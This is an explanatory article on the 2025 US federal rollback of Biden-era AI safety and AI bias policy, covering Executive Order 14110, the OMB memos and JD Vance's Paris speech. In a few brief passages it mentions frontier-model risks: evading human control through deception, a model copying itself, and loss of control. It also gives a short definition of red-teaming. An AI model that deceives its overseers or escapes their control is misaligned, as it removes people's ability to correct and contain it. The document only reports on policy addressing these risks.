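# The 2025 US federal turn against both AI safety and AI bias policy

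## Federal policy on AI safety and AI bias before 2025

In 2025 the second Trump administration threw out much of the federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Biden administration had built between 2022 and 2024. That policy was meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, such as an attack with an engineered virus or the loss of human control over AI systems. It was also meant to stop AI systems from discriminating against people who apply for a job, a loan or a public benefit. These two aims had different supporters, who often disagreed about which deserved attention. Biden's main instrument, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, addressed both.

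### The two agendas

The bias agenda has the longer history in Washington. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) dates its start to 2014. That year a coalition of civil rights groups published principles for the era of "big data", and the Obama White House warned that data analysis could undercut civil rights protections in housing, credit and employment. Computer scientists also held their first meeting on fairness in machine learning. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported racial bias in the errors of a program that scored criminal defendants before trial. By 2018 the field had a conference with more than 450 attendees. The field's demands mostly concerned decisions about individuals: that systems be tested on different groups, that people be told when an automated system is used to judge them, and that they be able to appeal to a human.

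The safety agenda focused on the risk that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, would cause harm on an unprecedented scale. Many of its supporters worked at leading AI companies. It gained wide public attention in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of academics in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Safety advocates wanted the government to know who was training frontier models and to have those models tested for dangerous abilities.

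Relations between the AI safety and AI bias camps were often poor, largely because of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention and money away from the harms AI does now. Critics who made this argument often added that AI companies benefit from the shift, because a speculative disaster doesn't call their current products into question. Safety researchers replied that AI abilities were growing too fast for governments to wait for harm to occur before acting.

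*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), an analysis of 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences, found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Some of this is ordinary specialization, since researchers in any field mostly write with their own colleagues. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which covers 3,555 papers, found that both groups nonetheless worried about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. A government could partly satisfy both with the same tools, above all testing and documentation.

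### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide written for Congress, that an order has legal force only if it rests on a power the president already has under Article II of the Constitution or because Congress delegated it. Courts can review whether the president had that power, and Congress can nullify an order that relies on power it delegated. A president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

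A president can usually undo a predecessor's executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

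Biden's AI order could make new demands of private companies only under the authority of a statute. For AI developers, he used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Laws such as the Fair Housing Act already prohibited companies from discriminating, and Biden could add instructions for agencies to enforce and explain those laws.

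### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 36-page text in the Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), opens with eight principles, the first on safe and secure AI and the fourth on equity and civil rights. Its definition of red-teaming covers both safety and bias. Red-teaming is a structured search for flaws in an AI system, in which testers usually play the attacker, and the flaws listed in the order include "harmful or discriminatory outputs," unforeseen behavior and misuse.

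The order's safety provisions focused on "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers a model learns in training) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The last example came directly from safety researchers' concerns. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses.

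Under section 4.2, the Commerce Department had to require companies developing such models, or intending to, to report three kinds of information:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response

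The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for those tests. In the meantime, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run for a list of dangers that included biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to copy itself. Biden set no pass mark, required no license and gave the government no power to stop a release.

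Nobody can observe a model's dangerous abilities before it exists, so the order used computing power to determine which models it covered. Until Commerce revised the threshold, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model of that type might help somebody design a pathogen. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines were in one data center, were connected by very fast links, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in about twelve days. Computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do, which is one reason to let Commerce revise the thresholds.

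Other safety provisions were less direct. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. He also told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Days after he signed the order, Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would do much of the testing and guideline work within NIST. The institute could not compel companies to submit models, and it was later renamed as its focus moved away from safety.

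Section 7, "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", reads very differently. It consists of assignments to officials, most with deadlines:

| Field | Who had to act | What the order asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Attorney General | A report within 365 days on AI in sentencing, bail, policing and prisons |
| Public benefits | Health and Human Services; Agriculture | A plan and guidance for states within 180 days, covering access to benefits and appeals to human reviewers |
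| Hiring | Labor | Guidance for federal contractors within 365 days on avoiding discrimination |
| Housing | Housing and Urban Development | Guidance within 180 days on tenant screening and on housing advertisements |
| Credit | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; Federal Housing Finance Agency | Encouragement to have lenders check their underwriting models for bias |

The last row uses a softer verb because the order's definitions exclude independent regulators from its commands, so Biden could only encourage them. In guidance of this type, an agency explains to landlords or employers how it interprets existing law. The guidance creates no new duty, but anyone who ignores it runs a legal risk. The government went further in health care, where the order's results by July 2024 included a final rule on how nondiscrimination requirements in health programs apply to AI (Defense One, 2024).

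To address safety, the order imposed one new legal duty on a handful of very large developers. Its program on bias was broad and affected far more people, but for companies it relied almost entirely on existing laws. Section 13 states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so nobody could sue the government for neglecting either agenda.

### From the Blueprint to binding rules for agencies

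By contrast, the president is in charge of the government's own use of AI. The rules for that use began with a white paper on protecting the public from harmful automated systems, which the White House science office published in October 2022. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, presented it as a vision for civil rights "in the algorithmic age". Its five principles are safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated systems. *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2022) states in a disclaimer that it is non-binding and "does not constitute U.S. government policy".

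A year later, Executive Order 14110 turned parts of the Blueprint into instructions. Section 10.1 told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the management of federal agencies for the president, to set minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Friedler and Selbst trace these practices back to the Blueprint. Friedler has an interest in that account because she helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the OMB memo, but the order supports their account by describing several of the practices as "derived from" the Blueprint and NIST's risk framework. These included assessing "disparate impacts", a term from civil rights law for practices that look neutral but harm one group more than another.

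OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued the resulting memo, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, the order's deadline. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), defined two classes of AI use. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. "Rights-impacting" AI served as a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. Young presumed that some uses were safety-impacting, such as controlling a dam or an electrical grid, and that others were rights-impacting, such as predicting whether an offender will commit another crime.

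"Safety" here concerned much more ordinary risks than the ones people feared from frontier models. An agency's own software might open the wrong floodgate or misjudge a patient. Young wrote that no system was too simple to count, and Friedler and Selbst point to a Department of Veterans Affairs tool that assesses patients' risks using logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. By comparison, the order's reporting duty began at 10^26 operations.

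For both classes, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system under realistic conditions and have an office that had not built it review the results. It then had to keep monitoring the system and train the staff who used it. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to check whether accuracy differed between demographic groups and whether the model might use a seemingly neutral attribute as a proxy for race or another protected trait. The proxy check has a clear precedent in the Blueprint, which calls for "protection against proxies for demographic features" (quoted in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document*, 2022). If the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for its decisions. It also had to consult affected communities, notify people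 of adverse decisions and, where practicable, offer human review and a way to opt out.

Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply or switch the systems off. But OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Young also excluded national security systems from the memo and exempted the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. The memo placed no direct duties on private companies, but its rules covered AI that agencies bought as well as AI they built, so vendors who wanted federal business had a reason to meet them. The deadline fell seven weeks before the change of president, which left little time to see whether the practices worked.

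NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, gives organizations a method for finding and reducing the risks of their AI systems. It stayed voluntary for companies. Biden's order used it for both safety and bias policy, citing it as a step toward civil rights and directing NIST to write a companion guide for generative AI as part of the safety work. Young only encouraged agencies to use it. The order also directed Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure such as power and water, and officials were then to take steps toward making all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

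### The Republican pledge to repeal the order

At a rally in late 2023, within weeks of the order's signing, Donald Trump promised to repeal it. Defense One reported that he also pledged to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. The Republican Party added the promise of repeal to its platform in July 2024. The Republican Party (2024) called the order "dangerous," saying that it held back innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the people building AI. The party promised instead to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing."

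The platform did not say which provisions of the order it opposed. Its complaint about left-wing ideas best fits the equity section, while its complaint about innovation could apply to almost anything in the order, including the reporting requirement for frontier developers. It did not mention catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner reported the innovation complaint in more detail, saying that critics thought the order was too strict and feared it would make the United States lose its lead over China. The claim that the order was too strict is hard to defend based on what it required of companies in 2024, but easier to defend as a prediction, given the planned rules for cloud providers and critical infrastructure.

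Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, argued in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that Biden had politicized the issue and derailed growing bipartisan momentum for a law by claiming so much authority alone. No one knows whether Congress would have passed a law, but a statute would have bound the next president until Congress changed it. Biden's order lasted only until January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office.

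## How Executive Order 14110 was revoked and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. On January 23, he directed officials, through Executive Order 14179, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Many accounts merge these two steps. The second mattered more for most of the policy, because revoking an order doesn't undo the memos, rules and appointments that came out of it.

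### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, through an order that has almost nothing to do with AI. Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists it as item 59, between an order on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* later put the total at 78 orders and memoranda. Trump's stated reasons for the revocations were diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, border policy and climate policy, and he gave no reason specific to the AI order.

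Trump gave one immediate instruction that applied to the whole list of revoked orders, telling agency heads to stop carrying out "unlawful and radical DEI ideology". That plausibly covered much of the equity work under Biden's AI order. He gave no matching instruction about AI safety. The list also included Executive Order 14091, a 2023 order on racial equity. OMB's memo M-24-10 had taken a key definition, that of algorithmic discrimination, from this order, and the memo stayed in force for the next ten weeks.

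Executive Order 14179 is entirely about AI, and its wording probably explains some of the confusion. In the opening section of the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But it contains no clause that revokes anything, and section 5 describes Biden's order as already "revoked". Trump instead used the order to assign work to officials. His advisers had 180 days to write an action plan, which became the AI Action Plan of July 2025. OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion on purchasing, M-24-18. The advisers for science, for AI and crypto, and for national security also had to review every action taken under Biden's order.

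The introduction calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but the operative sections set a different standard, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Those sections mention neither safety nor discrimination, apart from the word "Safe" in the title of Biden's order. Officials therefore had to consider whether a policy stood in the way of American dominance, but not what harm it prevented. Someone defending a rule about bioweapons or cyberattacks could appeal to national security, while someone defending a test for racial bias could cite little beyond "human flourishing".

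### Why the agencies' work outlived the order

An executive order directs officials to act, but their actions usually have their own legal basis. A final regulation issued under a statute binds people until the agency repeals it, normally after public notice and comment. Guidance is easier to withdraw, but someone still has to withdraw it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* says that the repeal of Biden's order nullified the order without addressing what agencies had done under it.

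The rest depended on the review. If the advisers identified an action as an obstacle, agency heads had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If that took time, they had to grant any exemptions the existing rules allowed in the meantime.

| Item | Main basis | What happened after January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and computing clusters | Biden's order, using the Defense Production Act | The president's instruction to collect them ended, and a proposed permanent rule stalled |
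| Companies' red-team results | The same | Compulsory disclosure lost its basis in the order; voluntary testing continued |
| Civil rights guidance on AI | Existing antidiscrimination laws | It stood until each agency withdrew it, as several did |
| OMB's two AI memos | Biden's order and two statutes | They stayed in force until OMB replaced them on April 3, 2025 |
| Chief AI officers | Biden's order and M-24-10 | OMB kept them |
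| Public inventories of agencies' AI uses | Trump's own 2020 order and a 2022 statute | They continued |

The reporting duty was the biggest loss for the safety agenda because it was the order's only new legal duty for frontier developers. The Commerce Department had begun with a mandatory survey, and by September 2024 it had collected the first responses from major AI developers and computing providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers and Cloud Computing*. That month, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) to make the reporting permanent.

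The bureau kept the order's general computing thresholds. It would have required quarterly reports on a company's plans for the next six months, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). As under the order, the reports would also have covered security measures and red-team results, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Mandatory Reporting Requirement for AI, Cloud Providers* (2024). Officials would have known about a very large training run before it began and about any dangerous abilities the developer found afterwards.

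Commerce's proposed reporting rule was unfinished and not yet binding when Trump took office, and no final version appears to have followed. Biden had based the rule on the Defense Production Act, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) notes. Revoking his order did not change that statute, so a later president could give Commerce the same instruction as long as Congress keeps the statute in force.

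The Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments on AI risks from leading companies in July and September 2023, before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Revoking the order did not cancel those commitments, but no law required the companies to keep them.

Biden's AI order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. In a letter to the Speaker of the House dated March 17, 2025, Trump reported the AI order's revocation and confirmed that the cyber emergency remained in effect.

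### From two risk categories to "high-impact AI"

OMB had to replace its memos because Congress had required guidance on agencies' use of AI in the AI in Government Act of 2020, and again in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Friedler and Selbst explain that the 2022 act also requires OMB to draw on an executive order Trump signed in December 2020, which sets out nine principles for federal AI and which neither he nor Biden has revoked. OMB's new director, Russell Vought, issued the replacements on April 3, 2025, ten days after the deadline.

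The main one, M-25-21, is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Vought merged Young's "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact AI". An AI system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights or privacy, on access to things like housing, credit or government services, on health and safety, on critical infrastructure, or on strategic assets. The definition still covers most of what Young covered, but it no longer includes effects on the climate and environment. Vought also dropped election infrastructure and many educational uses, such as detecting cheating and influencing admissions, from the uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An agency can still find that such a system meets the general definition.

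The table compares the main safeguards. Entries marked "rights only" applied under Young's memo only to rights-impacting AI.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (Young, 2024) | M-25-21 (Vought, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required, in realistic conditions | Required, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Required; benefits should meaningfully outweigh risks | Required; adds a cost analysis and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
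| Independent review | Required | Required |
| Monitoring | Human review at least once a year | Periodic human review "where feasible" |
| Accuracy across demographic groups | Agencies must measure it and reduce harmful disparities (rights only) | No specific duty; agencies look for violations of civil rights law |
| Proxies for race and other protected traits | Agencies should check for them (rights only) | No specific duty |
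| Notice of an adverse decision | Required (rights only) | Removed |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Required where practicable (rights only) | Removed, except in some pilot programs |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable (rights only) | Required "when appropriate" |
| Public input | Agencies must consult affected communities (rights only) | Agencies must offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate |
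| Failure to comply | Stop using the AI | Stop using the AI |

The last row is the strongest evidence of continuity. An agency that can't meet the minimum practices still has to switch the system off. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice on the same two grounds as before, but Vought added an exemption for pilot programs of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them. Both directors excluded national security systems.

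Merging the categories extended a few protections. Young required an appeals process only for rights-impacting AI, while Vought's version requires one for any high-impact system that affects individuals. But the merger also removed the separate list of duties for rights-impacting AI, which included the equity provisions.

Friedler and Selbst point out that the new memo never uses the words "equity" or "bias". Vought still lists outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic" among the sources of risk, and impact assessments must describe plans to deal with problems such as unlawful discrimination. But his memo covers only discrimination that the law already forbids, whereas Young had also told agencies to reduce disparities that led to "harmful bias" or decreased equity. Later that month Trump rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that best fits discrimination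 by algorithms.

Suppose an agency uses a model to decide who keeps a disability benefit. Under Young's memo, the agency had to compare the model's accuracy across groups and was expected to check whether data such as home addresses were standing in for race. It also had to tell people who lost benefits that AI had played a part. Under Vought's memo, the agency must still test the model, assess its impact and offer an appeal when appropriate. It doesn't have to tell people about the AI, although another law might require an explanation, so they may have a right to challenge an automated decision without knowing it was automated.

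Some of the other cuts are hard to interpret. The new memo has about 9,700 words, down from 14,700 in the old one, and Friedler and Selbst suspect that brevity was a goal in itself. Young wanted agencies to show that AI was better suited to a task than alternative strategies, while Vought asks them to compare its benefits with "existing agency processes". This change may weaken the test or only shorten the wording. Friedler and Selbst think the weakening on discrimination was probably intentional, given the administration's broader hostility to equity policy. The complete disappearance of two common words also makes an accident unlikely.

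The role of chief AI officer survived, but its emphasis changed. Vought gave agencies 60 days to retain or appoint an officer, who would "champion" the agency's AI goals. The officers still oversee risk management, but they must also promote adoption, and agencies must remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". An officer charged with spreading AI through an agency has less reason to block its use, though Young's memo had also combined innovation and risk management.

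### What changed in federal purchasing

Vought's second memo, OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), replaced M-24-18. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to renewals from that date. The minimum practices still apply to AI that an agency buys. Vought told agencies to judge, while they are still working out what they need, whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses. They must also bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent, and they should buy American AI wherever the law allows.

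In a less noticed change, the purchasing section of M-25-21 dropped a recommendation that covered both safety and bias. In M-24-10, Young had encouraged agencies buying generative AI, especially the dual-use foundation models covered by Biden's safety provisions, to ask vendors for red-team results on "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". This was the main place where OMB's rules for ordinary software addressed the most capable models, and it treated discrimination and danger as flaws that the same test could find.

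### How agencies have complied

Vought's memo moved the deadline for the minimum practices from December 1, 2024, to April 3, 2026. Agencies had until September 30, 2025, to publish either a plan for complying or a statement that they did not use AI and did not expect to. The largest agencies also had to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether agencies have met these requirements in substance, because the system depends on the agencies' own reports. Each agency decides whether a use is high-impact, reviews its own assessment and grants its own waivers. It must report waivers to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of them, or state that it has none. These disclosures are useful, but they don't show whether the testing was any good. The annual inventories could help. The 2024 edition listed more than 2,000 uses of AI across the government,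 and OMB had asked agencies to include information about risks and how they were reducing them. When Friedler and Selbst wrote, it wasn't clear whether OMB would keep asking for that information.

Agencies also have practical difficulties that predate Trump. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, found that agencies and vendors struggled to combine AI guidance with the ordinary purchasing rules, particularly in working out when to do a risk assessment. It describes the new memo as more flexible and more agency-driven. That flexibility may make compliance easier, but it also makes it harder to compare agencies' claims of compliance.

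### How burdensome was the old order?

The administration justified these changes by arguing that Biden's policies were onerous. In Executive Order 14179, Trump called them "barriers to American AI innovation". When OMB released the new memos, the White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, as saying that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The usual reply is that most of Biden's order was voluntary or bound only the government.

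The reply is mostly right about private companies, since the reporting duty reached few of them and blocked no releases. Even the business lobby's objection was fairly narrow. In comments on the proposed rule, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said that the Commerce Department had not justified quarterly reports and recommended annual ones. A better argument concerns where the policy was heading. The rule would have been compulsory and permanent, Commerce could have revised the thresholds, and the Bureau of Industry and Security described its purpose as ensuring that advanced AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". A company could reasonably wonder whether it would later be required to pass the tests it reported on.

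Barbaccia's complaint was about the government, where the burden was real. Testing, documenting and reviewing a system takes staff time, and agencies had only eight months to prepare. But the minimum practices took effect too late in Biden's term to explain much of a gap that had already been widening. Vought also kept most of these practices. The statutes required him to keep some guidance, and Lynne Parker, a senior White House science official who promoted the new memos, had worked on AI policy under both Trump and Biden. But neither the statutes nor Parker's experience required him to keep the independent reviews or the rule about switching systems off.

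Cost is a plausible reason for dropping the notices and opt-outs, since an agency that makes millions of decisions would have to run a human process alongside the automated one. It is a weaker reason for dropping the comparison between demographic groups, because an agency that already tests a model's accuracy and holds data on the people it serves can usually break down the results by group for little extra money.

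## Vance's Paris speech and its argument against safety regulation

In his January orders, Trump gave almost no reasons for opposing AI safety policy. Vice President JD Vance gave several on February 11, 2025, in a 15-minute speech to world leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris, his first speech abroad as vice president. He explained why the administration wanted to drop safety as a theme and tied that aim to its complaints about biased AI.

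### A summit that had already changed its theme

The summit series began as the AI Safety Summit, held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Attending governments signed a declaration on the risk of "catastrophic" harm from advanced AI. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to follow safety plans for their most capable models.

France renamed the event and turned it toward investment. The British had limited their summit to 100 people, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank. The French hosted more than 1,000 and announced commitments of over €109 billion for AI in France. The new International AI Safety Report, a scientific review coordinated by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was discussed in a back room. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British defense think tank,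 says that talk of AI's current harms was also "notably muted". The conference had already moved some way toward Vance's position when he spoke, and he said he liked its "deregulatory flavor".

### The four priorities and the argument behind them

Vance opened by saying that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not safety, the theme under which the series had begun. Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), a full transcript, has him listing four priorities:

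- keeping American AI the "gold standard" and making the United States other countries' preferred partner
- avoiding "excessive regulation", which could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"
- keeping AI "free from ideological bias" and out of the service of "authoritarian censorship"
- a "pro-worker growth path", on which AI creates jobs

He didn't set out the rest of the speech as a formal argument, but it contains one, which runs roughly as follows:

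1. AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but only if innovators are free to take risks. Heavy regulation would deter them.
2. The loudest calls for safety rules often come from incumbents, the companies that already lead the market, and such rules may protect them from competition.
3. When governments police misinformation, they decide which opinions adults may read. That is censorship.
4. Governments, businesses and nonprofits have used AI to promote social agendas. AI should be free of such bias.
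5. AI will make workers more productive and will not replace them, so fear of job losses is a poor reason to hold it back.

Vance concluded that governments should avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime" and concentrate on building. In his most quoted line, from a passage about energy, he said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety."

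The first premise is hard to dispute as Vance worded it, since "excessive" regulation is too much by definition. To support his argument, he needed evidence that particular safety rules are excessive, and he offered little. He credited America's "open regulatory environment" for the country's likely share of AI investment in 2028, which he put at over half of roughly $700 billion. He said the cost of complying with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, had led some smaller firms to block European users. He also criticized the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content. He never named the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI most directly, or any American safety rule.

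Vance had heard a rebuttal the night before at a dinner in the French presidential palace, where Alondra Nelson, who led the work on Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the supposed trade-off between safety and progress a "false choice". *Three Fallacies* (Nelson, 2025), the text of her remarks, gives the example of environmental standards, which drove the development of catalytic converters. Her example shows that rules can sometimes push an industry forward, and Vance's shows that they can burden small firms. Neither is much evidence about a duty to report safety test results, which is closer to what Biden had required.

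Vance's premise about jobs is an unhedged prediction that AI "will never replace human beings". He supported it by saying that the most immediate uses of AI mostly supplement people's work, but that is little evidence about later, more capable systems. After the speech, Miles Brundage, who had previously worked at OpenAI and had helped build a team on the economic effects of AI, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that "there is no plan to ensure such an outcome".

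### How Vance joined safety to bias

Vance addressed both safety and bias in about a minute of the speech. He first warned against "massive players" who would use AI to "censor or control users' thoughts". He then said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often incumbents, and told leaders to be suspicious when such a company asks for safety rules. Immediately afterward, he complained of "downright ahistorical social agendas", citing image generators that had put the wrong people in images of American history.

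Control connects these complaints. In Vance's account, powerful institutions want to use safety rules to decide what others may build, and content rules and model training to decide what AI may say. Someone who accepts this account has the same reason to oppose both AI safety and AI bias policy. His account also has populist appeal, because it describes big companies and foreign regulators controlling startups, graduate students and ordinary users.

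Vance's speech left out most of what the bias agenda was about. He spoke of ideological bias, meaning political or social views built into a model's answers, but did not mention algorithmic discrimination, such as a screening program that wrongly turns down Black tenants. His objection to censorship doesn't apply to that problem, since comparing a program's error rates across racial groups doesn't stop anyone from expressing an opinion. He also dismissed "safety" in general terms without discussing engineered viruses or AI systems that escape human control, so he never had to say why the government should not prepare for them.

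Vance's second and third priorities are also in tension. He promised that the administration "will ensure" that American AI systems are free from ideological bias. To do that, the government has to judge what AI systems say, which is also a form of control over speech, though a mild one if the government only sets conditions for what it buys, as Trump did that July.

### The safety concerns that Vance kept

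Toward the end of the speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said weapons like it are "dangerous in the wrong hands" and serve liberty in the right ones. He compared AI to the sword but conceded that "this doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window". He added that "focus matters" and that it now had to be on opportunity.

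The sword comparison gives a fair idea of which concerns Vance meant to keep. Earlier in the speech he had promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to keep dangerous AI capabilities from adversaries. Both promises are about who has the technology. Many safety researchers worry about loss of control, which could happen no matter who has it. The comparison leaves out that risk because a sword can't act by itself.

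Observers drew different conclusions from the speech. Brundage thought that Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, and pointed out that the concession went further than the summit's declaration in one respect, because it acknowledged a real problem. He also suggested that security was becoming "the new safety", a cause more likely to win support from both parties. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, read the speech as rejecting all precautions. The transcript supports Brundage on security, where Vance made specific promises. Brundage's suggestion about rules for extreme risks has weaker support. Vance proposed no such rules, and Brundage inferred that he might accept them because Vance had played down the other risks.

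### Do the big companies want safety rules?

Vance's point about incumbents is a version of the regulatory capture argument, that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. As in other industries, lawyers, paperwork and testing staff cost a small firm a larger share of its income than they cost a large one, so an established company can gain from a rule that raises costs for everyone.

There is some evidence for the capture argument in AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models, which could have kept newcomers out. Critics on the ethics side made the argument well before Vance did. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of tech companies, spoke of a "complete industry capture of this conversation". In the same remarks,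 which the institute republished, she predicted regulation that "further entrenches industry interests".

The companies behaved differently when a specific bill came up. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version, and Elon Musk endorsed it. The governor vetoed it. Mowshowitz writes more broadly that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon have all fought the relevant rules in public and in private, though outsiders can't easily check what companies say in private. He also calls the support from Anthropic and Musk lukewarm and says they "hardly count as Big Tech". That is a little too dismissive, since Anthropic is an incumbent among frontier developers, though much smaller than Google. But on SB 1047,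 at least, most of the biggest companies were on Vance's side.

AI executives at the Paris summit also largely sided with Vance. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral urged faster adoption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the main exception. In a statement Anthropic published, he called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said that governments should enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans and help outside evaluators measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These measures would have created some paperwork for Anthropic's competitors, but they were much less restrictive than requiring a license.

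The worry about competition is much weaker for rules aimed at the largest models than for a license that every developer would need. Biden's reporting duty applied only above a very high computing threshold, and SB 1047 mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The startups and graduate students whom Vance promised to protect were far below both thresholds. However, a well-funded challenger might eventually cross them, and a government could lower them later.

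From the New World, a newsletter that welcomed Vance's remarks, alleges "collusion" by top AI companies in spreading a "Doomsayer" narrative. The fight over SB 1047 makes a joint campaign for regulation look unlikely. But individual companies may talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, or to look responsible without accepting binding rules.

A company that wants a safety rule for selfish reasons may still be right about the danger. Its motive is a good reason to discount its word when there is little else to go on, but here there is other evidence. Brundage shares the worry about regulatory capture, which was part of his reason for leaving OpenAI, but he notes that people outside the big companies also warn of serious risks and that the International AI Safety Report seems well protected from industry influence. He adds that executives kept raising the alarm under Trump,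 when they had little to gain from it.

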